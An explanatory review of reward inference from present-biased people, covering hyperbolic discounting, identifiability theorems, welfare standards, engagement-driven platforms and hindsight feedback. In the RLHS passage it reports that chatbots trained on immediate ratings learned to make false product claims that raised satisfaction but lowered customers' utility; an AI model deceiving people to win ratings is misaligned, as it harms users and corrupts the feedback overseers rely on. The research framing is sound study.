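*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a person's planning depth can change from moment to moment. The method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the person's actions from an artificial agent's, and its output provides the reward function. The other is the agent's policy, which learns to earn that reward and so to act more like the person.

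Their method, SC-AIRL, fits a separate model to each participant in three parts:

1. A shared reward function applies at every planning depth.
2. A separate policy for each depth learns from that reward function. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing a road, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for driving.
3. A small network called a router looks at the current situation and gives each depth a probability. The prediction is the average of the four policies, weighted by these probabilities.

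The researchers train the first two parts together, weighting the four policies equally. They then freeze both parts and train the router to predict the participant's actions.

The word "depth" is somewhat misleading here, because every policy also has a critic, a network that estimates the value of what comes after the policy's last step. A policy with a depth of 2 relies on the critic sooner than one with a depth of 10. Kim and colleagues point out that if the critics were perfect, policies of every depth would evaluate actions in the same way on average. The policies differ because the critics are imperfect, so an inferred depth of 2 doesn't show that a person cares only about the next two steps.

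Kim and colleagues used data from two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people had up to 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The models predicted actions on maps or in traffic scenarios that they had not seen in training:

| Model | Correct predictions, road crossing | Correct predictions, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
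| One policy with a fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL was more accurate than the other methods that learn rewards. On road crossing, a version with a single fixed depth already had most of the advantage over the standard method, and letting the depth vary within an episode added 0.03. On the highway, letting the depth vary added 0.043.

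Behavioural cloning, which predicts actions directly without inferring rewards, did better on both tasks. On the highway, participants kept the same speed and lane 79.4% of the time, so a model that always predicted "no change" would have been right more often than SC-AIRL. When the models drove the car, though, SC-AIRL came slightly closer than behavioural cloning to matching how often participants overtook every car.

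Some of the improvement may come from averaging several predictors, which often reduces errors, rather than from modeling foresight. In one of the highway runs, standard adversarial IRL scored 0.624, the four policies with equal weights scored 0.688, and the router raised this to 0.720. None of the comparison models averages several full-horizon policies, so the experiments don't show how much of the increase from 0.624 to 0.688 comes from using different depths.

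All this evidence concerns predicted behaviour. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the participant's true one or use it in other environments. It correlates with the reward from the standard method at about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, but the two methods learn rewards in a similar way, so both could be wrong in the same way.

The learned reward at least differs from a simple record of what people did, unlike the reward in the first of the three odd pairs. When Kim and colleagues grouped road-crossing situations into ten types, the reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six of them. It seems plausible that people want to get across but wait for cars to pass. But without independent evidence of what the participants wanted, we can't confirm that the rewards are right.

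### Do the inferred depths reflect real differences between people?

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity. In the road-crossing task, the inferred depth varied less with the situation for more anxious people. The correlation was −0.295 (p = 0.033), but it weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after adjusting for how well people did at the task.

The correlation with anxiety also depended on how long the router had trained. The version that predicted unseen episodes best gave a correlation of only −0.08, while the longest-trained version predicted worst and gave −0.34. Kim and colleagues then simulated participants whose planning depth didn't depend on the situation, refitted the router, and still found a correlation of −0.24. The link with anxiety may therefore reflect which depths people use overall rather than how they adapt depth to the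 situation.

After adjusting for task performance, impulsivity correlated with the change in a person's depth near a vehicle at +0.423 on the highway (p = 0.003) and −0.245 in road crossing (p = 0.080). The opposite signs can be consistent, because participants near vehicles shifted on average towards deeper policies when driving and shallower ones when walking, and more impulsive people shifted further in the average direction for each task. But the highway measure was unreliable. When the researchers retrained the model, people's new values correlated with their old ones at only about 0.2.

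Participants in both studies also completed a delay-discounting task, which in the road-crossing study meant choosing between smaller immediate payments and larger later ones. The results could be used to check whether planning depth is related to patience, but Kim and colleagues report no such comparison. The deepest policies look less than five seconds ahead, so even a reliable measure of depth might be weak evidence of how someone values a reward next month.

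## If the learner has the right discounting model, is the inferred reward good enough to act on?

In their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that a person's rewards remain ambiguous even if the learner knows the discount function d(t), knows whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated, and has seen enough choices to know the exact probability of each one. The ambiguity does no harm if the learner only predicts what the same person will do in the same environment. It becomes a problem when someone plans with the inferred rewards but discounts differently from the person, as an assistant might to help the person overcome present bias.

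### Noisy choices for three types of person

A Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities depend on each action's Q-value under optimal play, but "optimal play" can mean several things when preferences can reverse. Skalse and Abate therefore define three Q-values and build a model on each. V(s, n) is the expected value of all rewards from state s onward, discounted as if n steps had already passed, so the next reward has weight d(n), the one after it d(n + 1), and so on.

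- The naive Q-value is the action's immediate reward plus V(s', 1), where s' is the next state and the person expects to follow whichever plan makes V(s', 1) largest.
- The sophisticated Q-value is also the immediate reward plus V(s', 1), but V now depends on what the person's later selves will prefer when the time comes.
- The resolute Q-value keeps counting from the start. At time t, the immediate reward has weight d(t), and the person adds the largest possible V(s', t + 1).

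(The paper's formula for the resolute case gives the immediate reward a weight of 1 at every time. This must be a slip, because a resolute gym-goer with a new membership would then value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6 and go home.)

With an alpha of 1 and d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the gym example gives these probabilities:

| Type of person | Value of buying a membership | Chance of buying | Value of exercising, once a member | Chance of exercising |
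|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| Naive | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |

The sophisticated person in this model foresees their present bias but not the noise in their choices. They expect that they will always go home after buying a membership, although they would exercise 27% of the time. In the model of Evans and colleagues, a sophisticated agent also foresees the noise in its later choices. It would value buying at −0.46 and buy 39% of the time, so a learner would infer somewhat different rewards from the same choices depending on which model it used.

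### Ties and endings

A sophisticated person's values can depend on how a later self breaks a tie. Suppose a person at a fork can choose a reward of 1 immediately or 2 one step later. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), both options are worth 1 at the fork. One step earlier, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the value of heading for the fork depends on which one the later self will pick. The same rewards could then lead to several behaviours, and the learner would have no single predicted behaviour to invert when inferring the rewards.

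Skalse and Abate solve this with a "canonical" sophisticated person, who chooses tied actions equally often. Heading for the fork is then worth 7/12, or about 0.58. This rule gives a unique answer, but a tiny error in a reward can noticeably change the behaviour it predicts. If the later reward is 2.01, the later self always waits and the fork is worth 0.67. If it is 1.99, the later self never waits and the fork is worth 0.5. Evans and colleagues' model doesn't have these jumps, because the later selves it predicts also choose noisily, and their choice probabilities change smoothly.

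The main results also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, so that hyperbolic values stay finite and the proofs can work backwards from the end. In Skalse and Abate's example without a fixed limit, a person can either take a reward of 1, after which there is a 99% chance of facing the same choice again two steps later, or start on a long route that gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps. Starting now is worth 100/30 = 3.3. Taking the small reward first and starting next time is worth about 4.1, so someone who expects to start next time will put it off. But taking the small reward every time is worth only 3.0, so someone who expects to do that would rather start now. Neither rule is stable, so a sophisticated person who follows the same rule on every visit has to choose at random.

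### What the choices leave open

The person's choice probabilities stay the same if and only if the Q-values of all actions in a state change by the same amount. Two reward functions therefore predict the same naive behaviour exactly when their naive Q-values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate call this naive potential shaping, and define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way. They also prove that for any true reward function and any choice of Φ, there is a reward function whose Q-values differ from the true ones by Φ. The learner therefore can't determine one number for each state, just as with exponential discounting.

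With exponential discounting, a simple formula gives the alternative from just the potentials at the two ends of each move. Other discount functions have no such formula in general, so we have to build the alternative backwards from the end of the episode. In the gym example, suppose we cut the benefit of exercise by 6, from 30 to 24. For a member deciding whether to exercise, the benefit is one step away and has half weight, so raising the reward for exercising by 3, from −16 to −13, keeps the value of exercising at −1.

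Viewed from the start, though, the extra 3 is weighted by 1/2 and the lost 6 by 1/3, so the plan to exercise is worth 0.5 less than before. A naive person intends to follow that plan, so the reward for buying must rise from −1 to −0.5 to keep their behaviour the same. A sophisticated person expects to go home anyway, so their reward for buying stays at −1. The adjustment to the reward for buying therefore depends on what the person expects to do several steps later.

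If we cut the benefit by the full 30, the naive person's rewards become 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit. Someone with these rewards likes buying memberships and gets nothing out of exercise, yet behaves exactly like the original naive gym-goer. A learner that wrongly assumed consistency had to reach much the same conclusion, and a learner with the correct model can't rule it out, however long it watches. A resolute plan based on the true rewards is to buy a membership and exercise, while one based on the alternative rewards is to buy it and go home. So the two sets of rewards can lead to different advice even if the planner uses the person's own discount function and differs from them only in being resolute rather than naive.

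Skalse and Abate don't characterise the ambiguity for resolute people. Resolute values depend on the time as well as the state, while rewards depend only on the state and action. A reward one step later counts half as much as an immediate one at time 0, but three quarters as much at time 2. If a resolute person can reach the same state at both times, a change to the reward that cancels out at one time usually won't cancel out at the other. Their behaviour may therefore reveal more about their reward than a naive person's, but nobody has worked out how much more.

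### Planning with a different discount function

Suppose a person can take a direct route that pays 1 and ends, or a longer route that pays 0 and then 4. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the longer route is worth 4/2 = 2. If it paid 5 and then −6, it would also be worth 5 − 6/2 = 2. The person makes only one decision, so it doesn't matter whether they are resolute, naive or sophisticated. With an alpha of 1, they take the longer route 73% of the time with either set of rewards.

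An assistant that discounts exponentially values the two versions differently:

| Assistant's gamma | Longer route, paying 0 then 4 | Longer route, paying 5 then −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The direct route is always worth 1. At a gamma of 0.9, an assistant that has inferred rewards of 0 and 4 on the longer route will recommend it, while one that has inferred 5 and −6 will recommend the direct route. Both assistants have the correct model of the person's discounting and fit the data perfectly.

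Skalse and Abate prove two theorems that generalise this. The person discounts with one function, d₁, and the planner with another, d₂, and each can be resolute, naive or sophisticated. For every true reward function, there is another reward function that leaves the person's behaviour unchanged but changes the planner's. If the planner is a consistent agent, this second reward function can also change which policy is optimal.

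How widely this problem applies depends on where the two discount functions differ. If they weight a reward one step away differently, it arises in every non-trivial environment. Skalse and Abate call an environment non-trivial if, somewhere in it, an action affects the chance of reaching a state from which the episode continues. Nearly all interesting environments meet this condition. Choosing one dish from a menu doesn't, because every choice ends the episode.

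If the functions agree at one step and differ only at a longer delay, the paper guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment. That delay must be at most the number of states minus one, since no episode can last longer. For example, a gamma of 0.5 matches 1/(1 + t) at one step. The assistant in the first row of the table can't give wrong advice on these two routes. But suppose the longer route has three steps and pays either 0, 0 and 6 or −5, 0 and 21. Both versions are worth 2 to the person. At a gamma of 0.5 they are worth 1.5 and 0.25, so the assistant's advice again depends on which one it has inferred.

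The proofs use loans like the one that separated Ann from Ben. For the broader theorem, Skalse and Abate add x to every reward for entering a certain state and subtract x/d₁(1) from every reward for leaving it. A naive or sophisticated person always discounts from the present, so the loan cancels out whenever they face the choice. For a resolute person, it is sure to cancel out only at time 0, because the ratio between successive weights changes later. The proof therefore has a gap for resolute people whose important choices come after the first step. The narrower theorem, about some environment, doesn't have this gap because its proof involves only one choice, at the start.

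Neither theorem measures how bad the advice would be or how often it would be wrong. In the example with two routes, a loan of x repaid with 2x reverses the assistant's choice only if x is above 52 when gamma is 0.51, 7 when it is 0.6, and 3.25 when it is 0.9. With a slightly wrong exponential factor, reversing a clear preference also took large and rather odd loans. Here the two discount functions differ a lot, so ordinary rewards are enough, such as 5 followed by −6, which could describe an evening of heavy drinking and the hangover after it.

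### Assumptions that could rule out the wrong rewards

The theorems allow any reward for any step, but a learner with more information about the rewards can do better. If it is told that the first step of the longer route is just walking and has a reward of 0, then only the version with rewards of 0 and 4 fits. Even being told that no reward is negative would be enough in this case. The first step's reward could then be anything from 0 to 2, and at a gamma of 0.9 the longer route would be worth between 2 and 3.6, which is always more than the direct route's 1. But if the person valued the longer route at 0.8 and usually went directly, it could be worth anything from 0.8 to 1.44 at a gamma of 0.9, and the learner couldn't determine which route to recommend.

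A prior can also help, but more data can't correct the relative odds it gives to two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If the prior makes rewards of 0 and 4 nine times as likely as rewards of 5 and −6, and rules out everything else, those odds will be the same after a million observed choices. With these odds, the longer route has an expected value of 3.2 at a gamma of 0.9, so the learner recommends it. It would recommend the direct route only if the probability of 5 and −6 were above 65%.

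One common prior, sparsity, favours reward functions with few non-zero values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it, among other ideas, to narrow down the reward functions that fit. In the example, sparsity would favour a single reward on one of the steps, and any such reward that fits makes the longer route better at 0.9. But temptation usually involves at least two rewards, a pleasant one now and an unpleasant one later, or the reverse. For the gym-goer, sparsity would favour the version in which exercise has no benefit, because that version has two non-zero rewards instead of three. Sparsity may therefore work worst for the people whose present bias matters most.

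Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if this holds for both the true and inferred rewards, the inferred one stays valid even when the effects of actions change. The proof also requires chains of links to join all the environment's states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that a similar condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering, up to a constant, a reward that doesn't depend on the action.

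Both results assume exponential discounting, and the restriction is not enough for the hyperbolic person on the two routes. Suppose the state in the middle of the longer route gives reward m, and reaching the end gives reward e by either route. To the hyperbolic person, the longer route is worth m − e/2 more than the direct one. This difference is 1 for someone with m = 1 and e = 0, and also for someone with m = −4 and e = −10, who dreads the end and takes the longer route to put it off. Under exponential discounting with a gamma of 0.9, the longer route is still better for the first person, at 1 against 0 for the direct route, but worse for the second, at −13 against −10.

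When several reward functions remain possible, the learner can choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the only candidates are the reward pairs (0, 4) and (5, −6), and the assistant's gamma is 0.9. Recommending the longer route loses at most 1.4 and recommending the direct route loses at most 2.6, so the longer route is the safer advice. Recommending the longer route with probability 0.65, and the direct route otherwise, would reduce the worst expected loss to 0.91.

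This worst-case loss also shows whether the data are good enough for a particular use, which the reuse theorems don't show. If the loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Their framework limits rewards to between 0 and 1. Some limit is needed here, because with unlimited loans the worst-case loss would be infinite whichever route the assistant recommended. The kinds of demonstrator they list don't include present-biased people, but the same calculation would work for any set of reward functions that fit the data.

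### Why inference can work in a small restaurant world

Evans and colleagues inferred preferences from a few walks to restaurants. This doesn't contradict these theorems, because their learner assumed a lot about the rewards. It assumed that utility comes only from restaurants, so it couldn't explain a route by supposing that one street corner is delightful and the next one awful. It also assumed upper and lower limits on the utilities, which exclude very large loans.

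Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, and a time-consistent person's choices would never reveal how the total divides between the two. At a gamma of 0.9, doughnuts that give 10 and then −10 are equivalent, from any distance, to doughnuts that give 1 and then nothing. A hyperbolic discounter's inconsistency helps the learner infer the division, because the relative weight of the two utilities changes as the person gets closer. From four steps away, utilities of 10 and −10 are worth 0.33, and so are utilities of 0 and 2. From one step away, the first pair is worth 1.67 and the second 0.67. Only the first pair can explain why Alice stops for doughnuts at a point where the café is worth 1.5 to her.

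The conclusion depends on the assumption that walking past things has no value. If Beth took the long route because she enjoys the view, the model could not represent this and might infer that she was avoiding temptation. Evans and colleagues included a preference for a long walk among the explanations that participants rated. An assistant in a real city would have to consider many such preferences, each of which would give it another possible explanation for a person's choices.

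### Cases without a proof

The paper doesn't analyse a learner that assumes the wrong non-exponential discount function, but the reuse theorems imply part of the answer. They describe pairs of people who behave identically but whose rewards lead to different behaviour under the learner's discount function. The learner infers the same thing about both people, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, even if rewards are judged only by the behaviour they lead to under that discount function.

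The size of the error is harder to determine. The STARC distance assumes exponential discounting. A present-biased person's ranking of policies changes over time, so a similar measure would first have to specify whether to use their ranking at the start or at some later point. No later paper seems to have proved a result about the size of the error in this case.

Later work has mostly handled the ambiguity by making assumptions. Kim and colleagues, who fitted planning depths to people crossing roads and driving, cite the 2025 paper as a reason reward inference needs an assumption about planning. Standard adversarial IRL learns a reward together with a separate potential-shaping term. Kim and colleagues set that term to zero because, over a limited number of steps, the potential of the last state doesn't cancel out. This gives all the planning depths the same reward function, but that function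 isn't unique, because it can still depend on any combination of state and action and so can absorb the same loans.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that stable behaviour exists for sophisticated agents in environments that never end, with or without a bonus for randomness. Their proof requires the discount weights to add up to a finite number, which is true of quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a delta below 1 but not of 1/(1 + kt). They also study an algorithm that repeatedly updates the agent's behaviour in response to its own predicted future choices. It converges when discounting is strong enough, but in one example with weak discounting it alternates between two policies forever. A learner that had to predict a sophisticated person's behaviour for each candidate reward function could run into the same problem. Cao and Wang assume the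 rewards are known, so how much behaviour reveals about the rewards in these environments is still an open question.

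## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should a learner serve?

Exact knowledge of the naive gym-goer's rewards, discount function and naivety would not determine how a learner should help. This person wants to exercise when planning ahead but wants to go home once at the gym. A designer who calls the second preference a bias and makes the learner correct for it has already decided that the learner should serve the first.

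People's choices can't settle this question, because everything a person does is consistent with two opposing views, which Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. One is that the choice made in advance is the better guide, because the person makes it at a safe distance from temptation. The other is that the choice made in the moment is better, because only then does the person properly appreciate the reward.

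*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives an example in which choices reveal even less. Someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty, but would be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split. Letting this person choose to have the unequal split imposed wouldn't reveal the preference, because choosing it would cause the same guilt.

### How different standards judge a smoker

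Suppose a smoker has a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, and a cigarette gives the smoker 2 units of pleasure immediately and 3 units of harm to health many years later. With a cigarette at hand, smoking it is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the smoker lights it. The day before, smoking it was worth 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5, so the smoker wanted to abstain. The same thing happens every day for a month.

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such cases by long-run utility. They imagine a period before the first choice, when the person has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. This amounts to setting beta to 1. Each cigarette is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the smoker should quit.

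In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing a sports broadcast worth 3, 8 or 13, respectively, and brings a later reward of 12, 18 or 18. The three days therefore have long-run utilities of 9, 10 and 5. With a beta of 0.5, a naive student keeps putting the paper off and writes it on Sunday, the worst day. A sophisticated student foresees this and writes it on Friday. O'Donoghue and Rabin also prove that a very slight present bias can cause a large loss, because a naive person may repeat the same small delay many times.

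Another common standard treats the person at each date as a separate self. It ranks one course of action above another only if at least one self prefers it and none prefers the alternative. By this standard, never smoking is better than smoking daily, because every self prefers it. Each self gains 0.5 from its own day's cigarette but loses 0.5 on every later one and 1.5 on every earlier one, whose pleasure is over but whose cost is still to come. For a single cigarette, the self who smokes it disagrees with the other 29, so the standard doesn't rank smoking it against abstaining. O'Donoghue and Rabin reject this standard as too strict, since one self can block a change that nearly all the others want.

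Bernheim and Rangel propose a standard that never overrules a choice. Option x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The smoker chooses to smoke when abstaining is possible, so abstaining doesn't count as better, either for one cigarette or for the whole month. An analyst may first exclude some choices, such as those made under confusion or manipulation, but Bernheim and Rangel want an explicit justification. Excluding choices made with a cigarette at hand would imply that the smoker should quit, and excluding choices made in advance would imply the opposite. Taken strictly, the standard doesn't even count the naive gym-goer's unused membership as a mistake, because this person ended up with it when staying at home was possible.

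A fourth standard is to serve the person's first self. Rasmusen (2012) explains that Gruber and Kőszegi use this standard in their argument for cigarette taxes, modelling a smoker as a series of selves and maximising the utility of the first one. In the example, the first self would like to smoke today and quit tomorrow.

| Standard | One cigarette, compared with none | A month of daily smoking, compared with none |
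|---|---|---|
| Long-run utility | Worse | Worse |
| Utility of the first self | Better on the first day, worse on later days | Worse |
| Agreement among all selves | No ranking | Worse |
| Bernheim and Rangel, with no choices excluded | No ranking | No ranking |

Robert Sugden objects to giving the planning self special authority. Some economists divide a person into a Planner, who thinks about the long run, and a series of Doers, who act. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden treats the continuing person as all the Doers together, and argues that competitive markets give them every feasible opportunity for exchange that they collectively want. On this view, a shop that sells cigarettes to the smoker is serving the smoker, even if the Planner would object.

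The Planner's statements may also be unreliable. Smokers who tell an interviewer that they want to quit may be saying what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as agreeing to pay a penalty for smoking, are better evidence of a wish to quit, but they don't show that this wish should outweigh the wish to smoke.

A learner should also be slow to conclude that a smoker has conflicting preferences at all. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from tastes, prices and peer pressure in youth than from differences in present bias. They still favour long-run utility and expect it to be seen eventually as the best single standard, but acknowledge that economists haven't agreed on one.

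### When hyperbolic discounting is not a bias

All these standards assume that the person's preferences really conflict. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that someone without such a conflict could also discount hyperbolically because they are unsure whether a delayed reward will still be there.

Schultheis and colleagues' model of discounting relies on the same idea. If rewards disappear at a rate λ, the chance that one survives until time t is e^(−λt). Sozou's person doesn't know λ but thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and their beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the chance of survival over these beliefs gives

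d(t) = ∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all positive values of λ. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve.

A simpler case shows why the curve flattens. Suppose half of all offers are safe, and each of the others has a 50% chance of vanishing each day. An offer has a 75% chance of surviving the first day, so a one-day delay reduces its expected value by a quarter. After ten days, nearly all the surviving offers are safe, so waiting an eleventh day barely reduces their expected value.

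Someone with a k of 1 per day takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. If their beliefs about the risk are accurate, there is a 50% chance that the $110 will still be available tomorrow, so waiting is worth $55 on average. A learner that mistook this caution for impatience and waited on the person's behalf would lose them $45 on average. A learner could also count the risk twice, by adding hyperbolic discounting when its model of the environment already includes the chance of losing the reward.

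If the learner knows that the offer is safe, it can tell the person, who would then have a reason to wait. Similarly, Carl, who walked to a closed noodle shop, would have changed his route if someone had told him the opening hours. A present-biased person might still take the $100 after being told the offer is safe.

A learner can tell the two apart by watching what a person does when the same offer comes due. Sozou's person, like the agent in Schultheis and colleagues' model, keeps to a plan to wait, whereas many people in the snack experiment abandoned theirs. This kind of uncertainty also gives people no reason to pay to restrict their own later choices. It therefore seems to explain how people treat promises of money better than how they treat snacks or cigarettes.

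O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that experimenters often delay both rewards so that neither is more certain than the other. But if present bias applies only to what happens now, this also removes the bias.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a person who looks ahead in a logically consistent way must care about overall well-being in later periods, and that this makes the person time-inconsistent. If so, changing one's mind isn't always a sign of error, but a learner would still have to decide which preference to act on.

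### Platforms that maximise engagement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that ignores conflicts between a user's preferences. The platform aims to make its users happy, but it observes only how long they stay, so it assumes that longer sessions are better.

Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a post or a video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self takes another one, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it loses interest, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. A user who visits the platform can then expect:

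number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the user sees while still interested, and the second covers those that follow. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if the expected utility isn't negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, more moreish content has these effects:

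| Moreishness p | Expected number of items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform raises moreishness, p, sessions get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility, and above that level the user suddenly quits. The exact zero depends on the platform being able to adjust p freely, but well before that level, raising p already increases engagement and lowers utility.

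The platform can't detect the problem from session lengths alone. If it kept p at 0 and raised q to 2/3, users would also see three items on average, but their utility would be 6 instead of 3. Maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Otherwise it can fail even if users aren't impulsive, for example when a platform replaces one good instructional video with a long series of mediocre ones.

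Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. They also suggest asking people how much of their time on the platform they regret.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, and mention that one could instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Someone who shared Sugden's view would want to count what the impulsive self gets from the extra items, and might disagree that the user gains nothing.

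### Asking people afterwards

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight after a conversation, before they know how the chatbot's advice turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later ratings work better.

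The RLHS study trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using a larger language model to play both the customer and the rater. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. In RLHS, the larger model simulated what happened after the customer's decision, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed, before giving a rating. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the customers' true utility, because the chatbot learned to make false claims about products.

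They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant was shopping for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with higher values for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one.

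| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, even though one chatbot was much worse. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when a chatbot can mislead people about the consequences. But the participants' mistakes came from false information, and the researchers had told them what to want, so the study didn't test whether hindsight helps with conflicting preferences.

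Hindsight is also biased when an activity is pleasant at first and unpleasant later. Suppose a late night out has a utility of +3 in the evening and −2 the next morning. Its long-run utility is +1, but the person who wakes up tired feels only the tiredness. If the learner asks for a rating then, it may conclude that the person should have stayed at home. Asking later replaces the evening self's judgement with the morning self's, so a learner might need ratings from several times to take both into account.

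### Helping people keep to their plans

A more active assistant could change a person's options so that their present bias does less damage. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this with as few changes as possible. In its model, an agent works towards a goal through a network of tasks. The agent counts the cost of the next task in full, but multiplies all later costs and the final reward by beta. It takes the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, reconsiders after every task, and gives up if the remaining cost seems larger than the reward. A second party, the principal, can add or remove links between tasks so that the agent completes certain tasks.

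In their example, an engineer with a beta of 0.5 will receive a reward of 36 for finishing a product, which looks like 18 along the way. There are three kinds of route:

| Route | Costs of the three stages | Total cost | Cost as it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with little testing | 10, 2, 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Default settings with partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Thorough work with full testing | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 20 |

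The engineer's team leader wants full testing. Removing the shortcut isn't enough, because the engineer then chooses the default settings. So the leader also adds a link, with a weight of 1, from the end of the first default stage to the later stages of the thorough route. The engineer sets out to use the default settings. After the first stage, the engineer counts finishing that way as 8 + 8/2 = 12 and switching as 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, so the engineer switches and completes the full test.

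This method exploits the engineer's inconsistency for the leader's benefit. By the long-run standard, the engineer would have gained 36 − 22 = 14 from the shortcut and now gains only 36 − 31 = 5. The same method could help the engineer if the engineer chose which tasks to protect, so the outcome depends on whose goals the principal adopts.

To use the method, the principal must also know beta, the reward and the cost of every task, which is information a reward learner would struggle to get. Even then, finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and it remains NP-hard for networks with a fairly simple, tree-like structure. Belova and colleagues' algorithm is efficient if the network is tree-like and the routes to the goal have only a few different costs.

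The law already has rules about whose goals an adviser should adopt. Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, who must act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss how AI systems could meet these duties. They distinguish an obedience model, in which the adviser follows instructions, from a best-interests model, in which it uses its own judgement for the client's benefit. They favour the second because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. They also imagine a court deciding that a social media company was negligent in using engagement as a measure of its users' interests.

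Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary could help correct time-inconsistent preferences. In their proposal, an AI would learn a client's reward function while assuming one level of patience, then give advice using the same reward function with greater patience. But Skalse and Abate's theorems give reason to be wary of this kind of reuse, and a duty to act in someone's best interests doesn't remove the ambiguity in the inferred rewards.

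Critics also call such corrections paternalistic. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" towards healthier choices, reply that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase. The broader meaning covers many cases but does not answer the charge of paternalism. The narrower one makes it more meaningful to say that people want the choices they are nudged towards, but it applies to far fewer cases. A smoker who keeps trying to quit seems to fit the narrower meaning, while someone who merely agrees that smoking is unhealthy does not.

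An assistant can avoid part of the charge by waiting for people to ask. A sophisticated gym-goer who signs a contract with a fine for skipping exercise has requested the restriction, although it still binds a later self who would rather go home. But requests can be hard to recognise. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) give the example of people who keep buying snacks in small, expensive packets. They may be trying to limit how much they eat, or wrongly expecting each time that they won't want much.

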